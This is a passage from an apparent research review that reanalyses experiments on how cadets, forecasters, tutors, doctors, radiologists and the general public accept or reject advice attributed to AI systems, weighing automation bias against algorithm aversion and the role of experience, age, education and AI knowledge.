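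These estimates are crude, because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change the cadets' 50% a great deal. Still, the estimates suggest the cadets may have been better at telling good advice from bad, a more favourable result for them than the article's.

### Does military training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI makes people more likely to use such systems appropriately, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in many other ways.

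The most obvious differences between the two samples are when and where they were surveyed. The public answered in 2022 in nine countries, and the cadets in May 2025 in one. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022. The first point is reasonable for accuracy, but the experiment measures how people respond to advice from an "AI algorithm", and chatbots came into general use between the two surveys. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the spread of chatbots. No statistical adjustment can correct for the difference in time, because every cadet answered in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022. Comparing the cadets only with the Americans in the public sample would at least remove the difference in country, but if the nine countries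 contributed equally, there would be fewer than 80 Americans.

The difference in practice scores is more worrying. The practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, yet the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Many of them may have misunderstood the task or not tried hard, while cadets invited by their own course director may have taken more care. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, which had no detectable effect on automation bias. But a score from five rounds is a noisy measure of skill or effort, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference.

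The results don't support the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice. The researchers combined knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to the topic into an index, on which cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. In the model, the index had no detectable effect on how often participants followed wrong advice, and the estimate was that higher scorers followed it slightly more often. Age had no detectable effect either, but everyone was between 18 and 26, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

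Opinions of AI did not predict the mistakes either. Average trust in AI was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, but they differed on particular questions, such as whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, people who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

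These results do not rule out an effect of military training in general. Every cadet had received it and hardly anyone in the public sample would have, so the model cannot separate its effect from that of anything else distinctive about West Point, including whom the academy admits. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would be a better test.

The cadets also showed no special resistance to AI advice. They switched in 6.5% of rounds after advice from an AI and in 6.1% after advice from a human, while the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between AI and human advice is not significant in either group. The cadets were less willing than the public to change their minds after either kind of advice. The article also gives overall switching rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, apparently on a different count, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

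The description of the adviser did affect the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description's effect on the cadets differs from its effect on the public by about 2.7 standard errors if every round counts as independent, so the difference is probably real. Kahn and colleagues see it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to the description did not help the cadets in this experiment, because "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, but it would be sensible outside a laboratory.

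### Forecasters who discounted all advice

Logg and colleagues found a similar general reluctance among people with much longer careers. They gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same advice on four questions, two of them within the professionals' field. Some participants thought the advice came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from another person or was the average forecast in an online tournament.

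The professionals gave advice 0.60 standard deviations less weight than the public did, so a randomly chosen member of the public would give it more weight than a randomly chosen professional about two times in three. The public also gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. Logg and colleagues found that the effect of the advice's source differed significantly between the two groups (interaction p = 0.025).

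The professionals were unreceptive to advice from other forecasters as well as from algorithms, so confidence in their own judgment is a better explanation than distrust of algorithms. Logg and colleagues mention a similar result from law, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts.

The professionals' reluctance seems to have made their forecasts worse. When the advice came from people, the two groups were about equally accurate. When it came from an algorithm, the public was more accurate, because the public used the advice and the professionals mostly did not. This interaction was also significant, but only just (p = 0.042), and it depends on three forecasts for which the advice varied greatly in quality:

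| Event | Probability in the advice | Outcome | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | Did not happen | 0.08 |
| The UK formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Happened | 0.42 |
| A Western government imposes sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Happened, days before the deadline | 1.55 |

The error score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident forecast of the wrong outcome, and answering 50% always scores 0.5. On the question about sanctions, anyone who ignored the advice and answered 50% did much better than someone who adopted it. With three different questions, taking less advice might have reduced the professionals' accuracy more, or even improved it. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals took less advice, but weak evidence about how much accuracy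 professionals usually lose by doing so.

The study also does not show whether the professionals' reluctance came from knowing the subject, because the main analysis pools all four questions and does not test whether they discounted advice more within their own field. The professionals were also seven years older on average. Some may have had little practice at forecasting, since they rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the public.

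### Tutors who were no better at the task

The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* included many more items and a condition without AI, so the effect of the advice can be measured. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople, judged whether a tutor's praise was effective. Praise for effort counts as effective, for example, but a bare "good job" does not. Everyone judged one set of 20 items without help and four sets with suggestions from GPT-4, which came with different kinds of explanation. In each of those four sets, 16 suggestions were right and four were wrong.

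The article reports that laypeople over-relied on the AI 74.4% of the time and tutors 66.0%. For under-reliance, the figures are 13.1% for laypeople and 19.5% for tutors. These averages are hard to interpret because they include the mistakes people made on the set without any AI. Separating that set shows how the suggestions changed each group's error rate:

| Items | Group | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Change in points |
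|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Tutors | 51.6% | 69.6% | +18.0 |
| AI wrong | Laypeople | 53.6% | 79.6% | +26.0 |
| AI right | Tutors | 25.1% | 18.1% | −7.0 |
| AI right | Laypeople | 22.3% | 10.8% | −11.5 |

Wrong suggestions from the AI raised the laypeople's error rate by 8 points more than the tutors', and correct ones lowered it by 4.5 points more. The tutors were therefore less receptive to the AI in general, and there is no sign that they were better at identifying its mistakes. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts each gap about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so even the general difference is uncertain. The article's own interaction test of whether AI improved one group's overall accuracy more than the other's was not significant (p = 0.34).

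Being receptive to the AI's suggestions improved accuracy in this experiment. In a typical set of 20 items, the tutors' greater caution prevented about 0.3 errors on the four items where the AI was wrong, but caused about 0.7 errors on the 16 where it was right. With AI, laypeople got 75.5% of items right and tutors 71.6%. Both groups would have scored 80% by copying every suggestion. If the AI had been wrong half of the time, the tutors' caution would have helped them.

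The tutors had no advantage in skill that would justify their independence. Without AI, they got 69.6% of the items right and the laypeople 71.4%. All participants had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have eliminated any head start the tutors had. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39, so this experiment can't separate the effect of professional background from that of age. The results may reflect how people behave when they regard a subject as their own more than how real expertise affects deference.

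### Doctors and a meaningless classification

Medical training did little to protect doctors against an AI's influence in two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Each doctor decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

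The classification had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Result | Drug works (105 doctors) | Drug is useless (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
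| "Lowly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the classification and still believed it after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. Treating those patients would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

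The doctors' treatment choices limited the evidence they saw. When the drug worked, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated for comparison. When the drug was useless, they left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered anyway, but they still rated the drug at 47 for such patients.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users in 2025, and they conclude that doctors have the same tendency to rely on AI recommendations as other people. The two sets of results look alike, but the article does not test the difference between doctors and laypeople statistically, and the researchers explicitly described the classification as AI-based only to the doctors. Doctors could therefore be somewhat harder to mislead than laypeople without this comparison showing it. Nobody saw the same classification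 from a human expert, so the experiments measure deference to a label on a patient, which may have little to do with AI. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability detectably changed how far they followed it.

The doctors in these experiments could not use their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented and they had no symptoms, test results or medical history to consider. The experiments tested whether doctors learn better than other people from a series of outcomes, and the results suggest that they don't, or not by much. A doctor who sees a real patient with a familiar illness has other reasons to doubt a wrong classification, and so may do better than these doctors did.

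### Are experts harder to sway?

The measures so far mix two reasons for resisting advice. Benk and Miller (2026) try to separate them in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people in the UK to decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, a design the researchers call hypothesis-driven.

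Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which describes yes-or-no decisions with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes sets that contain the theme from sets that do not. The threshold is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. Two people with the same sensitivity can make different kinds of mistakes if one needs less evidence to say yes.

The recommendations did not significantly change accuracy or sensitivity, but they lowered the threshold. It was 1.16 among people without help and 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three versions with a recommendation. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. The name is debatable, because a threshold of 0 favours neither answer and the recommendations moved participants closer to 0.

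Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. Showing that knowledge offers no protection would take an interaction test of whether the recommendations lowered the threshold as much among more knowledgeable participants as among less knowledgeable ones. All the participants were members of the public recruited online, and an "expert" here is someone who is good at word puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether professionals are as susceptible as laypeople.

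However, its two numbers, threshold and sensitivity, can also describe how people respond to advice in the other experiments. Professionals with a high threshold for changing their minds will follow less advice than laypeople, whether it is correct or wrong, while those with high sensitivity will follow less wrong advice and at least as much correct advice. Of the two, only high sensitivity makes someone a better check on a machine regardless of how often the machine is wrong.

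*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts tend to under-rely on AI and novices tend to over-rely on it. A difference in thresholds would produce this pattern. The forecasters and the tutors fit it, and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) may too. The more experienced pathologists tended to rely less on AI, and the researchers warn that experienced people may neglect accurate advice.

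The cadets are the group most likely to have had higher sensitivity than the laypeople, if the rough estimates from their switching rates are right. They were also the only group who, without help, clearly did the task better than the laypeople. The tutors did no better, the doctors had no relevant knowledge to use, and Logg and colleagues did not compare unaided accuracy in their main analysis. Plausibly, skill at the particular task helps people reject bad advice, while professional status mostly makes them reject advice, whether good or bad. This is only a hypothesis, because it depends heavily on one group of cadets, who differed from the public in many other ways.

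Researchers use the word "expert" to mean several different things, which makes the hypothesis harder to check. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, it means people who consider themselves knowledgeable, whether or not they have credentials. That is close to a measure of confidence, so one would expect such people to take less advice even if they knew no more than anyone else. The experiments also cover a narrow range of professions. Most of the national security professionals were US government employees or contractors, but none of the experiments tests officials who decide on benefit claims or permits. Such officials may have to choose whether to overrule a score, and their mistakes harm applicants.

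## Experiments that compare specialties and experience within medicine

Comparing doctors with each other tests the effect of experience better than comparing professionals with laypeople, who differ in many other ways. A radiologist who has read mammograms for five months and one who has read them for ten years belong to the same profession and can judge the same images on the same scale. Researchers can also usually establish the correct answer in advance, often by asking a panel of specialists. The test is still imperfect, because experienced doctors are also older, and doctors who were bad at a specialty may have left it.

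In several of these experiments, doctors with more experience or more relevant training accepted wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, which suggests skill and not just stubbornness. But wrong advice still often misled experienced doctors, and radiologists who had an accurate AI underused it.

### Mammograms with a simulated AI

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The suggestions were right for all 10 mammograms in a practice set and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table adds each group's size, from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and average experience, from Diagnostic Imaging's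 *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

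On the 12 images with a wrong suggestion, the very experienced readers chose the right category about five or six times, and the inexperienced readers about two or three times. This gap is more than four standard errors from zero, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, so chance differences between readers are unlikely to explain it. The gap between the two junior groups is less than one standard error, which isn't surprising because both were near the start of their careers.

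The very experienced readers rejected more of the wrong suggestions than the other two groups did. All three groups rejected a correct suggestion about one time in five, so the very experienced readers were not just ignoring the advice.

The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Someone who believes this should nearly always follow the AI. Their mistake was partly the belief itself, which the AI's ten practice suggestions, all correct, would have encouraged.

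The drops overstate deference, because nobody read the images without suggestions. The experiment also had only five very experienced readers, and its AI was wrong 30% of the time on images the researchers had picked. A real system might make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research, not as proof of harm.

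### Eardrums before and after advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, measured what people decided alone before showing them AI advice. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

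Hedman and colleagues summarise the AI's influence with two ratios, both based on cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer or could have corrected it:

- The automation bias ratio covers people who were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion. It divides the number of times they ended up wrong by the number of times they stayed right. Across all participants, that was 174/148, or about 1.2.
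- The aversion ratio covers people who were wrong at first and then saw the right suggestion. It divides the number of times they stayed wrong by the number of times they ended up right, which was 746/784, or about 0.95.

A ratio of 1 means that the two outcomes were equally common, so a person with a right answer who sees a wrong suggestion has a 50% chance of ending up wrong. It does not mean that the AI had no influence. A ratio r is easier to interpret as a percentage, r/(1 + r):

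| Experience | Automation bias ratio | Right answers that became wrong | Aversion ratio | Wrong answers that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 0.68 | 40% |

The most experienced doctors did better on both measures. Their knowledge of eardrums explains this better than a general distrust of AI, which could not have improved both. When the screen shows "fluid behind the eardrum", a doctor who knows the signs of fluid can look for them, and so is more likely to confirm a right suggestion and reject a wrong one than a student who doesn't know the signs and has to guess.

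The evidence of a difference is stronger for right advice than for wrong advice. The aversion figures for students and the most experienced doctors differ by about 2.7 standard errors, but this treats every decision as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty. The gap in automation bias is only about 1.3 standard errors, because it is based on three images and on the minority of people who had judged them correctly.

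Those three images were also hard. Students got 35% of them right without the AI, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three diagnoses, so many of the "right" answers they gave up may have been lucky guesses. Some people would also have changed their minds on a second look without any advice. Even when the AI agreed with a right first answer, people switched to a wrong one 9% of the time.

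The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%. This was the largest fall of any group, at 20 points, compared with 18 for students and 15 or 16 for the others. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, apparently because their ratio was below 1. These doctors started with more right answers, so they could lose the most percentage points while losing the smallest share of their right answers.

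### Radiologists and other physicians

Specialty training seems to have a similar effect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in them. Each case came with a proposed diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told about half the participants that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

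When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement with it as a correct diagnosis, so their accuracy figures really show how often people accepted the advice:

| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Average share accepted | 50% | 62% |

The gap in the bottom row, calculated from the two rows above it, is about a third of a standard deviation and 2.8 standard errors from zero. The radiologists also accepted more of the right advice, about 90% compared with 75%. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, although they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice, so these shares may overstate its influence.

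The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, and the two estimated effects were almost identical. But radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. Gaube and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion among experts only, but they analysed the two groups separately, and the label's effects on their ratings differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The ratings are better evidence that radiologists can rate AI advice lower than a colleague's and still follow it as often.

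Even the lower ratings did not reappear in a second experiment. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians from the same specialties only correct advice, some of it with the problem marked on the image. The radiologists rated advice from the AI and from a human almost equally, and they were more confident in their own diagnosis when they thought the advice came from the AI.

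The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). Despite the article's title, this is weak evidence that the non-specialists benefited more, because the two gains differ by well under one standard error.

### Radiologists who used an accurate AI too little

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem with a real AI in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They hired 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of different diseases from chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an AI trained on more than 220,000 X-rays. The study treated the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

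The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Participants moved their estimates towards the AI's, reducing the average distance by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly according to Bayes' rule. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

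log-odds after advice = constant + b × (AI's evidence) + d × (own log-odds before advice)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its output would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner would give this evidence a weight (b) of 1 and their own opinion a weight (d) of 1, with a constant of 0. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, b was 0.29, d was 1.10 and the constant was 0.40. The radiologists gave their own opinion roughly the right weight, but gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance "automation neglect". The value of 0.29 cannot be compared with the weights of advice in other experiments, because it applies to log-odds rather than the distance between two estimates.

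Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's output is eight times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without it. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%, but the fitted formula gives 37%.

Giving an AI too little weight can waste good advice, but cannot by itself make decisions worse than they would be without the AI, because a person who moves only part of the way towards the best estimate still ends up closer to it. However, the AI did make the radiologists less accurate in cases where its predictions were uncertain, so they must also have been making another mistake.

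Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both opinions come largely from the same image. If a harmless shadow looks like pneumonia to the radiologist, it may well look like pneumonia to the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. The radiologists therefore counted some of the evidence twice, while making too little use of what the AI could add.

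### How both mistakes occur in one profession

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The same habit of mind can produce both. The radiologist in the pneumonia example might diagnose pneumonia in any patient whose probability is above 50%. If the patient with the 20% estimate is ill, the radiologist rejects correct advice, because 37% is still below 50%.

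Suppose the radiologist gives another patient, who is healthy, a 45% chance of pneumonia, and the AI wrongly produces the same output. The formula raises the estimate to 69%, so the radiologist follows the wrong advice. An experimenter who counted mistakes would record one case of under-reliance and one of automation bias, even though the radiologist used the same formula both times. A perfect reasoner would have estimated 87% and also got the healthy patient wrong. Following wrong advice therefore does not show that someone gives a system too much weight, particularly when they were unsure to begin with.

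The choice of cases also affects which mistake researchers find. Dratsch and colleagues made almost a third of their suggestions wrong and recruited many beginners, so participants had many chances to show automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues tested working radiologists with an AI that was better than most of them, so the larger loss came from good advice that the radiologists didn't use.

### False alarms and misses from real systems

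Researchers have recently tested how experienced readers respond to mistakes by commercial AI products. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a program that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. The program had marked at least one harmless spot in ten of the scans.

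The inexperienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the program, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of the places where the program gave a false alarm, but with it, this fell to 23%. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for board-certified radiologists and stayed at 63% for board-certified neuroradiologists.

The false alarms also led the residents to recommend more follow-up MRI scans at these places, 21 instead of 9. But the residents gained the most from the program's correct marks. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the neuroradiologists' share rose only from 94% to 97%.

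Each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could account for much of any difference between groups. The experiment also can't separate the effect of experience from that of age or sex, because the residents were all women aged 26 to 30 and the neuroradiologists were all men aged 36 to 50. Experience did not remove every reason to defer, as two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them.

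Experience may offer less protection when the AI fails to mark something. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes an experiment led by Adnan Taib in which readers with considerable experience examined 60 mammograms. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers without AI found 71% and readers with AI found 39%. Readers with AI also searched less actively, making 0.44 eye fixations per second compared with 0.47.

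False alarms did not have this effect. When the AI had wrongly flagged healthy breasts, readers cleared 39% of them with the AI and 21% without it. The low figure without AI suggests that these images also looked suspicious to people, but it is unclear why a false alarm would help anyone dismiss them. There were only 14 cases of each kind, so the improvement may not recur with other images.

A false alarm gives an expert a spot to check, and knowing what an aneurysm or a tumour looks like helps the expert dismiss the alarm. When the AI marks nothing, an expert who searches less may never look at the cancer. This would explain why the neuroradiologists resisted false alarms while experienced mammogram readers missed cancers. However, the report of Taib's experiment doesn't compare the experienced readers with beginners, so it doesn't show whether experience gives some protection against misses.

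### Do less experienced doctors gain more from AI?

Reviews of AI in medical imaging often find larger benefits for less experienced readers. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally improved most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports the same tendency in several studies, but notes that many had only one reader at a given level of experience.

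Beginners can benefit more than experts from AI advice without deferring to it more. Suppose an AI is always right, a beginner is wrong on 40 of 100 cases and an expert on 10, and both accept the AI's advice half the time when it contradicts them. The beginner then corrects 20 mistakes and the expert corrects 5.

Among qualified radiologists, experience may make little difference. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists and used the same 324 patient cases as Agarwal and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI assistance reduced average error by 0.47 among the half who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 among the other half. But years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict who would benefit.

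Yu and colleagues used all three traits to predict which radiologists would benefit more and which would benefit less, but the two groups improved by almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.09. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.3, so the traits could still account for perhaps half of the 0.83 gap between the radiologists who actually benefited more and those who benefited less.

Yu and colleagues also show how researchers can wrongly conclude that AI helps weaker radiologists most. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will look weak, and will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more when the team measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when the team used separate cases for the two measurements.

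Their measure can also hide differences in deference. A radiologist who often follows the AI's advice does better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, and may have the same average improvement as one who ignores it. Experienced and inexperienced radiologists could therefore benefit equally from an AI while following it to very different degrees.

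## Experiments on age, education and knowledge of AI

Experienced doctors are usually older than beginners, so experiments within medicine can't show whether age itself affects deference. Comparisons between fields have a similar problem, because engineers tend to know more about AI than historians do. Experiments on the general public can help separate these traits. In those that measured age and education, neither made much difference to how often people followed advice. Knowledge of AI may matter slightly more. There is some evidence that a little knowledge is worse than none or a lot, but it is weaker than it looks.

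### Is a little knowledge of AI the riskiest amount?

Horowitz and Kahn ran their aircraft experiment on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They predicted that deference would rise and then fall with knowledge of AI, based on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They expected complete beginners to distrust AI and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as is warranted.

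To test this, the researchers scored each person's background in AI on an index with three parts:

- Knowledge, worth one fifth of the index, was the score on two quiz questions about AI.
- Familiarity, worth two fifths, was whether people had heard about AI from friends or family, in the news or elsewhere.
- Experience, also worth two fifths, combined coding experience with having used particular applications and recognised them as AI.

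Knowledge got the smallest weight in the index because the quiz was so hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions completely right. The index therefore mostly measures exposure to AI and provides little evidence about people with technical training.

The researchers then estimated how often people would change their answer after seeing AI advice, holding other traits constant:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
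|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four rows show the expected rise and fall, but the effects are small. The rise from 20% to 25% on the whole index is one extra switch in every 20 rounds, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

The fall is also less certain than the rise. The figures for the whole index come from this formula, where B is a person's score:

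log-odds of switching = 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B² + terms for other traits

The formula peaks when B is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But the average score was 0.23, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Judging from the average and the spread of scores, only about one participant in ten was past the peak. The 16% in the table seems to be the prediction for a score of 1, but the highest score was about 0.9, for which the formula gives roughly 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

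The squared term is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that deference falls among the most knowledgeable people. A curve of this kind has to come down eventually, so it can fit well even if deference rises and then levels off. The raw averages do fall, but they peak at a score of about 0.2, while the fitted curve peaks at about 0.4. Between those scores, a range that includes perhaps 40% of participants, the curve shows deference rising and the raw averages show it falling.

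Even if the curve is right, it shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to. Horowitz and Kahn describe the low end as algorithm aversion and the peak as automation bias. But the advice was right only about half the time, and participants got about half of the practice rounds right on their own, so switching in 25% of rounds was not clearly worse than switching in 20%.

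A figure in the article's appendix compares switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that spoiled a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these switches as AI background increased. This suggests that people with more background were better at choosing when to switch. It could also mean that their first answers were wrong more often, giving them more mistakes to correct.

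The researchers fitted the curve only to rounds with AI advice. If people with a middling background also switch more often after advice from a human analyst, their knowledge of AI explains little of the curve.

It may also be out of date, because the survey took place in 2022, before chatbots came into general use. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI tools reached 53% of the population within three years. High scores on familiarity and experience may therefore be more common now. Someone who reads about AI in the news and uses a chatbot every day would score much higher than most people did in 2022, without necessarily knowing any more about how these systems fail.

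### Other evidence on knowledge of AI

Later experiments provide little evidence that knowing about AI protects people from following it too readily. In the comparison of cadets with the public, the same index had no detectable effect on how often people followed wrong advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) even found that people with higher AI literacy deferred more to an AI, although the task was unusual.

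Their participants could take one or both of two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers said that an AI had predicted each person's choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it expected the person to take Box B alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. In one study, 41% of people took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided its contents.

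People who scored higher on AI literacy, a measure of how well they recognise, use and evaluate AI systems, were more likely to leave the dollar (p = 0.011). Age, education and other social characteristics showed no association with the choice. The analysis was exploratory and covered many traits, so the literacy result could be due to chance. Leaving the dollar also differs from following advice, because the AI recommended nothing, and some philosophers would defend the choice if the predictions were accurate. At most, the result is evidence against the idea that people yield to AI because they don't understand it.

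The experiment by Nahar and colleagues is closer to a test of authority bias. In January 2026, they asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Different groups saw the same comments under different labels, and rated the flawed ones as follows on a scale from 1 to 5:

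| Label | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants accepted bad reasoning more easily when they thought a person had written it. They were lenient towards the human rather than harsh on the AI, since comments attributed to the AI got about the same rating as those without a label. The Greek teachers showed the opposite pattern, letting a harsh mark from an AI stand more readily than one from a colleague. However, rating a stranger's comment differs from taking advice, because participants had no decision of their own to change.

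Nahar and colleagues also recorded people's expertise in AI. Adjusting for expertise and other background traits did not change their conclusions, so differences in expertise between the groups do not explain their different ratings. The adjustment doesn't show whether the label swayed experts as much as everyone else, which would require an interaction test. The researchers also recorded field of study and have published their data, so others could run the same test for engineering or humanities graduates.

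### Education

In the nine-country experiment, more educated people were slightly more willing to change their answer. The switching rate rose with each step up a six-level education scale, by 0.7 percentage points after AI advice and 0.5 points after human advice. Across the whole scale, the increase was 3.5 points for AI advice and 2.5 for human advice. The difference between the AI and human effects is less than one standard error. More educated people may therefore be a little more open to advice in general, but there is no sign that they defer to machines in particular.

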